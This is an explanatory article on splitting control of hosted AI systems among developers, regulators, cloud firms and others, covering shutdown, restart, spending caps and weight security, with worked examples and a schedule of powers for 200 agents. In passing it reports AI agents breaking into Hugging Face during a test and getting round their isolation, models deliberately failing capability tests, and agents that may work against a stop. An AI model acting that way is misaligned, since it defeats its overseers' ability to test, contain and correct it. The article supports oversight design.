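# Dividing Control of AI Systems: Shutdown, Budget and Security Powers Held Outside the Developer

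## What it means to split control over an AI system

Control over an AI system is split when the company that runs it from day to day does not hold every power over it. An outside party, such as a government agency, an independent board or a cloud company, holds a few of those powers. They may include the power to stop the system, cap the money and computing it can use, order security measures, or decide when a stopped system may restart. Until recently this was a subject for specialists, but in 2026 it became a political issue, mostly under the name "kill switch", which makes the problem sound much simpler than it is.

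### How a hosted model runs, and who touches it

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its day, is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training determines these numbers, which are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, a process called inference. Software loads the weights onto specialised processors in a data centre, and the processors use them to compute an answer to a user's request.

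With a hosted model, the developer does not publish the weights. Customers send requests through a website, app or programming interface, and the host can close an account, refuse a kind of request or turn off the whole service. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, copies spread to machines that nobody has a list of, and the developer cannot recall them, even if ordered to. Proposals to split control are therefore mostly about hosted models.

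An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions over many steps with little human involvement. It combines a model with ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) illustrates this with an email. The model only produces a request to send the email, and an ordinary program that holds the password to the mail account sends it. Somebody can stop that program by revoking the password or cutting the connection, whatever text the model goes on producing.

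Several parties each control part of a working agent. According to Perez, the developer usually controls the model and the servers that run it. The business that uses the agent (the deployer) controls its connections to tools, and either the deployer or a cloud company operates the server that runs the agent's program. A chip maker or a regulator may have some control over the processors, and a utility or the data centre can cut the electricity.

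A developer can have less control over its model when another company runs it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to the *Data protection* page of AWS's technical documentation, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS owns and operates, and the developer has no access to those accounts, their logs or anything customers type.

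Military use seems to split control even further. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company responded in a federal appeals court in April 2026, saying that it cannot see its models once the Pentagon has deployed them and has no technical means of shutting them down. According to an earlier statement on the company's behalf, quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Anthropic can supply updates only if the government and its cloud provider approve. Anthropic had a strong reason to argue this, since the government feared sabotage, but AWS describes much the same division for its commercial customers in routine documentation.

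The state mostly influences these parts indirectly. It buys models, sets rules for the companies that run them, and can work through intermediary firms. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how compute providers could act as such intermediaries by verifying their customers' identities, keeping records and classifying the work that runs on their machines.

### Reserved and delegated powers

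A reserved power is a power over an AI system that an outside party keeps and the developer cannot use or cancel alone. A delegated power is one the developer may use day to day, within stated limits, without asking permission. The outside party is called the holder of the reserved power, and whoever runs the system, usually the developer, is called the operator.

Both terms have counterparts in business and government. Investors in a company often sign an agreement listing "reserved matters", such as issuing new shares or selling the business, that the directors cannot decide without the investors' consent. In the United Kingdom, the Westminster Parliament has its own list of reserved matters, including defence and foreign policy, and the Scottish Parliament can legislate on anything not listed.

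The comparison breaks down in an important way, because someone has to check whether the holder of a power over a running AI system is physically able to use it. That question doesn't arise for an investor, who can block a share issue just by withholding a signature.

### Capacity, authority and duty

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, define a kill switch as something that lets an organisation rapidly shut down a process it believes is contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants routinely have them. The definition suits a refinery because one company typically owns the plant, decides when to shut it down and employs the people who do it. These roles are less clear for AI. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticises lawmakers who want kill switches for leaving unclear who would activate them, what they would shut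 off and when that would be justified.

Control over shutting down an AI system covers three different things. Technical capacity is the practical ability to stop the system, which requires a working control and somebody with access to it. Authority is the right to decide that the system should stop. Duty is the obligation to carry out that decision, normally with a penalty for refusing.

Perez thinks capacity and authority have to connect but "need not reside in the same actor". For example, a regulator can order a company to use a control that the law requires the company to maintain. A panel advising California's governor proposed roughly this arrangement in November 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), state officials would gain the authority to order an emergency shutdown, and developers of large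 systems would have to demonstrate that they have the capacity to shut their models down. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that the recommendations need legislation and that California currently has no such power.

That is a deliberate split. Accidental ones are easy to find:

- Authority can outrun capacity, as in June 2026, when Anthropic could not single out the foreign users that a US government order covered and withdrew two models from everyone.
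- Capacity can exist without public authority. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build in a stop button or something similar for the person who oversees it, but Perez finds that no public authority has the power to press it.
- Duty can drift away from capacity. Under the same Act, a firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the system's legal provider. The company that trained the model and still operates it then sheds the provider's duties for that system, so the duty to act may land on the party less able to act.

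Perez took some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, had two language models from rival laboratories code each one, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of them, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Among the cases where a stop had been possible in principle, those involving deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores mostly lacked authority, meaning that somebody could have intervened in practice but nobody had a clear right to. Those involving vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the capacity to intervene. These findings about what was missing deserve less weight than the count of stops, because they rest on language models' judgements about something that never happened. The pattern is still useful to anyone drafting a law, because a law can easily grant authority but can't by itself create a working control.

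*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the technical means of stopping an AI system will protect nobody unless identifiable people have the authority, information, independence and time to use them. For example, an official with the right to stop a system cannot prevent damage if they hear about the problem only after the damage has occurred.

### Four arrangements, from advice to a key

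A good test of any split is what happens when the outsider and the developer disagree.

An outsider who may only advise can test the model, warn the company and perhaps publish, but the developer still makes the final decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this describes most laboratories today. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to admitting embedded evaluators in September 2026. These are independent testers with ongoing, employee-level access inside a company. They should see far more than an ordinary auditor does, but access alone does not give them the power to stop anything.

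An outsider with a veto over release can do more. The developer may train and test the model but cannot offer it to the public until the outsider agrees, much as a drug company waits for a licence. The United States has no general veto like this. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models, and its drafters expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing under that scheme. Even so, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request, under protest. The bigger weakness of a veto is that it applies only at release. It does not affect models already on the market or cover what happens inside the company beforehand. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test in July 2026.

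The power to order an operator to stop an AI system applies to systems that are already running. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets state agencies require a temporary suspension after a serious incident, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But these orders only work if the operator has a working way to stop the system and is willing to use it.

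The strongest arrangement gives the outsider a key or device that the system cannot run without. Researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator renews their authorisation at intervals. Perez points out that this reverses the default under a stop order, where the system runs until somebody objects. The arrangement depends much less on the operator's goodwill and much more on the outsider's competence, because a lapse or mistake by the outsider could turn off a system that was doing no harm. Perez found no instrument in force that covers the processors, so for frontier models this remains a proposal.

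Capacity, authority and duty sit in different places under each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Who has the authority to stop | Who has the technical capacity | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Operator | Operator | Nothing, beyond any promise to listen |
| Veto over release | Outsider, before release only | Operator | Hold the model back until the outsider agrees |
| Stop order | Outsider | Operator | Keep a working control and use it on command |
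| Key or device | Outsider | Outsider | Leave the lock in place |

A designer can combine these, and none has to begin with a statute. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a laboratory first publish who holds each power, which it can do without anyone else's agreement. A contract could then give an outsider the power to stop the system, and a law could later make the arrangement harder to undo.

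### Perez's four questions

Picking an arrangement settles who holds the power. It leaves open when they should use it, and on whose word. Perez asks four questions of any stop:

1. What is it possible to stop, how quickly, and with what damage on the side?
2. Who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objection?
3. What evidence is enough to justify stopping?
4. Whose knowledge counts, both in calling for a stop and in disputing one?

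His simple case is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone present may press it, it stops the steps at once, and the danger is visible and takes no expertise to recognise, but the button can still fail to protect people. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, outside Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. The faster response suggests that a button and a right to press it are not enough, though one rescue doesn't prove that the campaign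 worked.

The opposite failure is a needless stop. Making a stop button easier to use also makes it easier to misuse, even on a machine with one button. An escalator that halts abruptly can throw people down, and Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalators' stop buttons for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

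All four questions are harder to answer for an AI agent. There is no single thing to stop. If the developer halts the model, instructions already sent may still go through, and if the deployer cuts off one tool, the agent's program may try another. Stopping the agent also doesn't undo the messages it has sent or the payments it has made. It is unclear who may give the order, since the developer, deployer and infrastructure company can each stop only part of the system. An agent may also accept an order from the wrong person. In one documented case, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and transfer its administrator privileges.

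The evidence for stopping an AI system is weak in ways that the evidence for stopping an escalator is not. Often the regulated company itself judges whether the danger is great enough, and the system can distort the evidence, since models in experiments have deliberately failed tests of their own abilities. Perez adds that a capable agent may work against the stop itself, but he notes that the experiments show only that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

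The present rules look weakest on the fourth question. Banks, hospitals and airlines often encounter problems with an AI system before its developer does. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its own use and report the matter, but it has no say in whether the system keeps running for everyone else. Airlines do not build their aircraft either, but they have their own engineers and flight data, and can also rely on independent accident investigators. Perez finds no equivalent for AI. Deployers cannot inspect the model, regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate one, and both rely on the developer's account. As a result, a holder with full legal authority to stop a system may still have to ask the company that runs it whether there is any reason to do so.

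## Deciding which powers to reserve and which to delegate

An outsider who has to ask the operator what is happening inside an AI system can't sensibly make every decision about it. Most decisions, such as which email to answer first or whether to retry a failed request, don't deserve an outsider's attention anyway. The designer has to find the few powers worth reserving, and the safest way to do that is to start by listing every power over the system.

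Ten powers cover most deployments: releasing the system, changing its underlying model, giving it tools, spending money, using computing power, changing security settings, pausing, shutting down, restarting and deleting. A pause lasts minutes or hours and leaves everything in place, while a shutdown ends the service until somebody decides to restart it.

Suppose a developer runs 200 agents that answer customers' emails, chase late deliveries and issue small refunds for an online retailer. The developer is the operator, and an outside holder has a duty officer on call day and night.

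### Five tests for each power

Most of the ten powers can be used either to tighten a control or to loosen it, and it helps to separate these uses before testing anything. Taking a tool away from the agents by mistake causes a delay, but adding one by mistake may let 200 agents delete customer records. The designer can therefore usually let several people tighten a control and think harder about who may loosen it. This doesn't hold where people depend on the service, such as ambulance dispatch, because stopping it is also dangerous.

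Each power then faces five questions:

1. Could anyone undo a wrong decision? A pause ends when somebody ends it, but a stolen copy of the model weights stays stolen.
2. Who gets hurt? If the agents run up a computing bill, the operator pays. If they email out customers' addresses, people who had no say in the matter pay.
3. Does the operator profit from doing nothing? Each hour of a pause costs it revenue, so its managers have a reason to find the evidence for pausing unconvincing.
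4. Is there time to ask? A holder who replies the next working day is useless against a fault that does its damage before lunch.
5. Who has the information? The operator's engineers can usually tell a faulty update from a busy afternoon, and an outsider often can't.

The holder of a power has reason to reserve it when a wrong decision could cause irreversible harm or harm outsiders, or when the operator has money at stake. The holder has reason to delegate it when decisions must be made quickly or when the holder is poorly informed. Often both kinds of reason apply. For example, a mistaken refund is hard to recover and the retailer bears the loss, but there isn't time to consult a duty officer about each one. The holder can instead set a limit in advance, say $100 per refund, and let the operator act within it.

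Some existing rules are weak on the question about profit. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable, but Perez points out that the company itself decides whether a model's risks are unacceptable.

The power to release a model is a strong candidate for reserving, since the operator has strong commercial reasons to go ahead and there is normally time to ask for approval. The same applies to changing the model when the new one is different enough that the old test results no longer apply. Otherwise an operator could get approval for one model and replace it with another a week later. Small fixes can stay with the operator.

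Deleting an AI system's weights or logs can destroy the evidence of what went wrong, but if they are kept, they could be stolen. An operator may also want to delete the evidence after an embarrassing incident. Among the American proposals Perez examined, only the AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to preserve the weights and telemetry (automatic records of the system's activity) after an order to stop.

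### Why to share the pause and reserve the restart

Suppose the operator, the retailer and the holder all watch the agents, and each has a 60% chance of spotting a serious fault within an hour. If any one of them may pause the agents, the chance of a pause within that hour is about 94%. If all three must agree, it falls to about 22%.

For restarting, by contrast, requiring more decision-makers to agree lowers the risk. Suppose each of the three independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging a faulty system to be safe. The chance of a wrong restart is nearly 49% if any one of them may restart it, 20% if a single designated decision-maker decides, and below 1% if all three must agree.

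These figures assume that the three judge independently. That is optimistic, because they probably all rely on the developer's logs, and the riders at Davis station showed that many people can have access to a button without anyone pressing it. Sharing the power to pause also makes needless pauses more likely. For the retailer, though, a needless pause means some slow replies, which is worth accepting to catch more of the real faults.

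American offshore drilling rules, published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), make a similar distinction. Anyone on a facility may order a stop to work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and whoever receives the order must comply immediately. Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger is over, and the operator must document that decision in writing. Hurwitz notes in the trade magazine *Offshore* that one could argue for leaving the decision to the task's supervisor, who is also responsible for shutting the task down in an orderly way. But the supervisor is often the person most eager to resume work, because they have a task to finish.

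Under a nuclear rule in the eCFR, a company whose reactor exceeds a safety limit must shut it down, review what happened, and record the cause and the basis for its corrective action. The company may not restart the reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorises it.

The nuclear rule covers breaches of specified limits, whereas a rig worker can stop a job over a frayed cable. If a federal official had to approve the restart after every such stop, workers who expected a three-day wait would hesitate to call one. This reluctance to pause is the main drawback of reserving restarts.

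A designer can borrow from both rules by letting the operator lift a precautionary pause itself, in writing, if the agents breached no limit and harmed nobody outside. After a breach, or when the holder ordered the pause, only the holder may lift it. Perez found no instrument in current AI law that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

Raising a limit is much like a restart. Both let the system do more, the operator usually profits, and there is usually time to ask for approval first. Lowering a limit is more like a pause, so the people who share the power to pause can also share the power to lower limits.

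### Spending caps, computing quotas and expiring credentials

A spending limit is probably the easiest reserved power to check, because an overseer can see that a model has spent $10,000 without having to know why.

The retailer's 200 agents normally spend $40 a day each on computing and paid services, or $8,000 in total, and the holder has set a cap of $10,000 a day. A fault then multiplies their spending by ten, to $80,000 a day or about $3,333 an hour. If the fault starts at midnight, when the day's budget is untouched, the cap cuts the agents off after three hours and limits the day's bill to $10,000 instead of $80,000.

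The cap puts no such limit on the harm done in those three hours. If each agent normally sends 100 emails a day and the fault also multiplies that by ten, customers receive 25,000 emails before the cap takes effect, and nobody can recall them. A single email with the customer database attached would do more harm than all the wasted computing.

A cap on total spending over the previous 24 hours works much better than a daily budget that resets at midnight. With a midnight reset, a fault that begins at 11:20 p.m. can use up the old day's allowance and then run for three more hours on the new one. With the 24-hour cap, normal spending over that period is $8,000, so a tenfold fault reaches the $10,000 limit in about forty minutes at any time of day, after roughly 5,600 emails. The cut-off must then stay in force until somebody lifts it. Otherwise the agents would start up again as soon as enough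 of the old spending dropped out of the total.

A cap on the whole fleet also misses small faults. One agent spending at ten times its normal rate adds only $360 a day, so five of them could continue indefinitely without reaching $10,000. A second cap of $50 a day on each agent would catch them. No spending cap would catch an agent that makes bad decisions while spending its usual amount, and Perez thinks that agents in realistic settings often go wrong gradually, through steps that each look sensible. He cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened, which suggests monitoring agents' actions as well as their spending.

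Spending is a poor measure of activity when the operator owns its processors, because no one bills it for the extra work. A spending limit also becomes looser as prices fall, since $10,000 buys twice as much computing once the price halves. A computing quota limits activity directly, in processor hours, requests per minute or the number of agents running at once. For the retailer, the quota might allow 200 agents and forbid any agent to start another.

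A limit on requests per minute acts from the first minute, but it can delay the point at which a spending cap stops the agents. Suppose it holds the faulty agents to twice their normal rate. They take six hours to reach the spending cap instead of forty minutes, and in that time they send 10,000 emails, more than they would have sent at full speed. Hitting the rate limit for more than a few minutes should therefore trigger a pause, even if the agents haven't reached the spending cap.

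A credential is a password or digital key that lets a program use an account, and it can expire. The agents might need a new credential every hour to reach the refund system, and the holder could switch off the service that renews them. Every agent would then lose access within the hour, even if the operator's staff were asleep or unwilling to act. Shorter lifetimes would stop the agents sooner, but a brief failure of the renewal service would then halt 200 agents that were working properly. Expiry also wouldn't stop an agent that had obtained some other key.

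### The market access rule and Knight Capital

Stock markets already divide control of automated systems in a similar way. Investment firms with their own trading software often connect to an exchange through a broker. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, to govern such arrangements. The client decides what to buy and sell, but the broker sets a limit on the client's total exposure and must have controls designed to reject any order that would exceed it before the order reaches the market. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), published in the Federal Register, requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions.

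The SEC staff's non-binding *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains what that means in practice. Only the broker may adjust a client's limit during the trading day. The broker may use another company's software to enforce the limit, but the supplier must be independent of the client. The broker chooses the limit and should be ready to show why it chose that amount and how it meaningfully restricts the exposure.

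The SEC's main exception lets a broker delegate certain regulatory checks, by written contract, to a client that is itself a broker and knows the final customer better. The broker may not do this if the client is trading for its own account, and it remains responsible for the checks even after delegating them.

A broker can lose its own money when a client overreaches, so it has a reason to set a tight limit. A regulator or independent board that sets an AI company's cap would have less reason to keep it tight, because raising it risks little more than the regulator's or board's reputation.

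Knight Capital's trading failure on 1 August 2012 shows that a limit achieves little when nothing enforces it. Knight, a broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new software in late July missed one of eight order-routing servers, which still held an old, unused routine. The new software reused the switch that had once activated that routine, so when customers' orders arrived with the switch on, the missed server ran the old routine and began sending orders to the market. An earlier change had disconnected the function that counted completed purchases, so the server kept buying and selling after it had filled the customers' orders.

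Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. An SEC press release gives the 4 million figure as orders, but the formal findings give it as completed trades and put the number of orders only in the "millions". Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm's monitoring tool depended on a person watching it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Some of Knight's other limits ignored orders that had been sent but not yet completed. An AI spending cap can fail in the same ways, for example if it relies on billing figures that arrive an hour late or ignores purchases that an agent has agreed to but not yet paid for.

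Knight's staff then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old routine on those servers too. The SEC found that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. NYU Law's enforcement database entry, *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, records a $12 million payment, and Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* describes the case as the SEC's first under the rule.

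The case is much better evidence for automatic limits than for outside ones. The broker had exclusive control of the limits, and the fault was in its own router. But an outsider who could only order a stop by telephone might not have done much better, since each minute spent finding out what was wrong would have cost about $10 million.

### Security powers

Control over where the model weights are kept and who can copy them should be among the most strictly reserved powers, because budget caps, pauses and shutdowns don't work on a stolen copy. The operator may run the weights on approved machines, but it needs consent from the outside holder of this power to move them elsewhere or to let anyone new copy them. The holder doesn't need its own copy, which would give thieves a second target.

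Moving the weights should also require two people's approval, which guards against mistakes as well as disloyalty. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation of its new software, and the SEC thought a simple double-check could have averted the disaster. The second person has to see what they are approving and be free to refuse. Two engineers who answer to the same hurried manager offer less protection than two people with different bosses, and sharing keys with an outsider can offer even more.

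Network isolation means cutting a system off from every connection it doesn't need, and it is easy to leave a gap. In the July 2026 test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another, but Perez reports that they communicated through a shared store of software components, which they were supposed to read but not modify. A rule that only banned internet access would not have covered this. A better rule lists everything the agents may reach, specifies whether they may read or write to each, and forbids the rest.

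OpenAI also provided an example of a security measure short of a shutdown. In August 2026, it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety framework. According to Perez, the company continued developing Astra but paused internal work on it that did not meet tighter security controls, and moved the model into isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access. OpenAI made that decision itself, but a holder with authority over security could order the same measures.

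The usual principle for the operator's delegated powers is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires. *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, Popovski's commentary for the Governance Institute of Australia, applies this principle to what can influence an agent, what the agent can access, and how it can act on the outside world. For example, a refund agent reads emails from strangers, any of whom can try to give it instructions, so it shouldn't also be able to export the customer list. Popovski wants boards to approve a written statement of authority for each agent, covering the decisions it may make, its thresholds, when it must escalate, and what it must leave to a person. He puts the responsibility mainly on the business that deploys the agents. That makes sense for the retailer's refund system but not for the model's weights, which the retailer never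 sees.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes a standard catalogue of software risks, ranks "excessive agency" among the leading risks of applications built on language models. It recommends narrow permissions and human approval before consequential actions. Perez observes that neither halts a system that is already running, so narrow permissions make the reserved powers less likely to be needed but do not replace them.

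The holder also needs authority to order a fix. The order should state the required result and deadline but leave the method to the operator, whose engineers know the code. The offshore drilling rules in the eCFR work roughly this way. After a safety audit finds deficiencies, the company must send the regulator a plan that names the people responsible for correcting them. For exploratory drilling in the Arctic, the regulator may order a full or partial shutdown if the plan or the progress on it is unsatisfactory.

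Knight's failed repair is a good reason to pause a dangerous system before trying to fix it. An earlier loss at the firm also suggests checking whether a fix covers more than the fault that prompted it. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight made changes aimed at that particular fault, and the SEC criticised it for not considering more broadly whether it could prevent erroneous orders.

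### A schedule of powers for the 200 agents

The whole division of powers for the retailer's agents can fit on one page. The figures are illustrative, and a hospital or bank would need different ones.

| Power | Who may use it | Limit | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Operator proposes, holder agrees | Only the model and the uses that the operator tested | Holder answers in 10 working days |
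| Change of model | Operator for small fixes; holder for a new model | A fix may not add abilities or tools | Holder answers in 5 working days |
| Tool access | Operator or retailer may remove a tool; holder must agree to new tools that pay, delete or publish | Refunds of up to $100 each, with a separate daily total | Removal at once; holder answers in 2 working days |
| Spending | Any party may lower the cap; only the holder may raise it, apart from a standing margin for the operator | $10,000 over any 24 hours and $50 per agent; margin up to $12,000 and $60 for one day, twice a month | Holder answers in 4 hours |
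| Computing | Operator within the quota; holder beyond it | 200 agents at once; no agent may start another; credentials last one hour | Holder answers in 4 hours |
| Security settings | Operator may tighten; holder must agree to loosen them or to move the weights | Two people approve; exceptions for tests expire with the test | Holder answers in 2 working days |
| Security fix | Holder orders, operator carries out | Order states the result, not the method | Operator sends a plan in 24 hours |
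| Pause | Operator, retailer or holder, each alone | One agent or all of them | Takes effect in 5 minutes |
| Shutdown | Operator or holder | Operator keeps weights and logs | Takes effect in 15 minutes |
| Restart | Operator's duty manager after a precautionary pause; otherwise the holder | Written reasons; cause known and corrected after a breach | Holder answers in 24 hours |
| Deletion | Operator and holder together | Nothing that an investigation may need | 30 days' notice |

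The standing margin under "Spending" exists because legitimate demand can also reach a cap. A holiday rush that raised spending by 40% would hit the $10,000 limit after about fifteen hours, and the retailer would lose its agents on one of its busiest days. The margin lets the operator keep the agents running while it asks for more budget.

The schedule also has to settle what happens if the holder doesn't answer. For releases, raised limits and restarts, a request that gets no answer should count as refused, since an operator could otherwise get its way by asking when the holder is unlikely to respond. The operator then needs somebody to appeal to when a deadline passes, or a negligent holder could keep a harmless system switched off for weeks. The offshore rules usefully require that everyone know at all times who has the final authority, including when it passes from one person to another.

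### Signs of reserving too much or too little

A holder with too many powers soon stops reading the requests. Signs of this include long queues followed by many approvals within minutes, and security patches delayed while they wait for a signature. The operator's staff may also start to avoid asking, for instance by describing a new tool as a small fix. They may make fewer precautionary pauses because restarts take a long time, rather than because fewer are needed.

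A holder with too few powers tends to learn about decisions afterwards. It may discover from an invoice that the operator raised a limit, or find that the operator restarted the agents overnight after a serious breach. Another sign is that the operator renews a temporary increase every month until nobody remembers the original cap. The operator may also be able to escape a limit by opening a second account or moving some of the agents to another cloud company.

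A cap that has never taken effect may be well chosen or too high to matter. The operator and holder can find out by simulating a tenfold fault on a test copy and timing the cut-off. A holder's record of never refusing a request is harder to interpret, because the operator may ask only for sensible things. To check, a senior person on each side can agree on a plainly unsound request, slip it in among the real ones, and see whether the duty officer approves it.

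## Choosing who holds the reserved powers

Almost every row in the schedule for the retailer's agents has a "holder", who could be, for example, a minister, a regulator, a judge, a cloud company, a charity that controls the developer, or a tester who works in the developer's office. The choice matters even if all of them are honest and competent, because they stand to lose different things from a stop and from a disaster, and so would stop the same system at different times.

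### When different holders would stop

Suppose that stopping a system costs C and prevents a harm H, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Leaving the system running costs p × H on average, so stopping is worthwhile when

p > C / H

If a stop would cost $200 million and the disaster would do $20 billion of damage, a holder who weighed everyone's losses equally would stop the system whenever the probability of disaster exceeded 1%.

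Most holders feel only some of the losses. If a holder bears a fraction a of the cost of stopping and a fraction b of the harm, it stops when

p > (a / b) × (C / H)

A developer loses all the revenue from a stopped system, so a is 1. But most victims of a disaster may be strangers, and if lawsuits and lost reputation cost the developer only a tenth of the damage, b is 0.1 and the developer waits until the danger reaches 10%. The public would blame a security agency for the whole disaster, so its b is 1. The agency feels perhaps a tenth of the loss from a stop, mostly as complaints, so its a is about 0.1 and it stops the system when the danger reaches 0.1%.

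The developer's threshold for stopping the system is a hundred times the agency's, even though both have the same evidence. At a 3% chance of disaster, the expected harm is $600 million, three times the $200 million cost of stopping. But the developer expects to pay only $60 million of that harm, so it keeps the system running. At a 0.3% chance, the expected harm is $60 million, so stopping loses $140 million on average. The agency still orders a stop, because it weighs $60 million of blame against $20 million of complaints.

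Each time the developer fails to stop, the error costs $900 million, averaged evenly over dangers between 1% and 10%. Each needless stop by the agency costs $90 million, averaged over dangers between 0.1% and 1%. But small alarms are probably much more common than large ones. If they come ten times as often, the developer and the agency do equal damage over the years, so an agency that stops everything isn't automatically the safe choice.

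A designer can also change how much of the damage or the cost of a stop the holder bears, instead of changing the holder. A law that made the developer pay for half the damage would lower the developer's threshold from 10% to 2%, at least if the company had $10 billion to pay. An agency that had to cover half the cost of each stop from its own budget would raise its threshold from 0.1% to 0.5%.

### What the formula leaves out

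The biggest omission is that nobody knows p. Holders with the same threshold can still disagree about p by a factor of ten, and the developer, whose threshold is the least cautious here, usually has the best information. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how badly even the developer can misjudge. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, reports that on 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the test but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

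The formula also assumes that a stop prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 2%. The formula also treats stopping as a single decision, but a holder can pause first and learn more. A pause that costs $1 million has a threshold of only 0.005%, provided it is long enough to find the fault. An overcautious holder therefore does much less damage with a pause than with a long shutdown.

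Some of C falls on people outside the dispute, such as a hospital that uses the system, and some harms can't sensibly be priced. The developer can also keep incurring costs while its models are off. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, and rent would presumably still be due during a stop.

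Holders may have motives unrelated to C or H. A minister could use a stop to punish a company, or refuse one before an election. Operators also react to who holds the power. If an agency shuts systems down over a 0.1% chance of disaster, the operator's engineers have good reason not to record risks of that size.

### The candidates compared

It matters most that a holder has no stake in how the developer fares, knows what the system is doing, can act in time to prevent damage, and can be made to explain its decisions. The entries below are rough judgements, and a well-drafted law or contract could improve several of them.

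| Candidate | Independence | Information | Speed | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister or security agency | Free of the developer's profits but not of politics; may also be a customer | Intelligence reports, but needs the developer's help to test a model | Hours, with legal power | Legislature and voters, often behind secrecy |
| Independent regulator | Good, if it doesn't depend on industry for staff and methods | Good once it has inspectors, which takes years | Days or months; hours with emergency powers | Courts and legislature |
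| Court | Very good | What the parties bring, some of it under oath | Days at best, often years | Written reasons and appeals |
| Cloud provider | Poor if it invests in the developer or competes with it | Computing use and accounts, often little else | Minutes | Its shareholders and its contracts |
| Non-profit parent or trust | Depends on shared directors and money | Potentially everything | Days, or less with staff on call | Mainly state attorneys general |
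| Auditor or embedded evaluator | Depends on who pays | Periodic for an auditor, close to an employee's for an evaluator | Minutes for an evaluator, if it had the power | Whoever appoints it |
| Customer | May depend on the system itself | Its own use only | Minutes, for its own use | Its own management |
| International body | Independent of companies but not of states | What states let it see | Months | Member states |

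Cloud companies can stop a model quickly because it runs on their machines, but they are also becoming part-owners of the developers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how several of Anthropic's suppliers bought its shares when it went public in November 2026. Google invested about $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers to help finance the bills, bought about $1 billion of stock. A supplier that owns shares in its customer loses money on its investment if it stops the customer's model. Google has a second conflict of interest because it sells a rival model and could gain from the shutdown.

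A court is much better at making people answer questions than at responding to an emergency. For example, much of what the public knows about how OpenAI's safety committee has used its powers comes from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. An international body would be slower still. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, about two months after the attack. Rivals can check each other across borders, and Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the missile-site inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1987. But those inspectors checked whether each country was keeping its promise and had no power to order anyone to stop anything.

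None of the candidates does well on all four criteria, so it makes sense to divide the powers. An evaluator or cloud company could have the power to pause a system, since speed matters there and a mistaken pause does little harm. A regulator could decide on long shutdowns and restarts, and a court could hear appeals.

### A government evaluator without a veto

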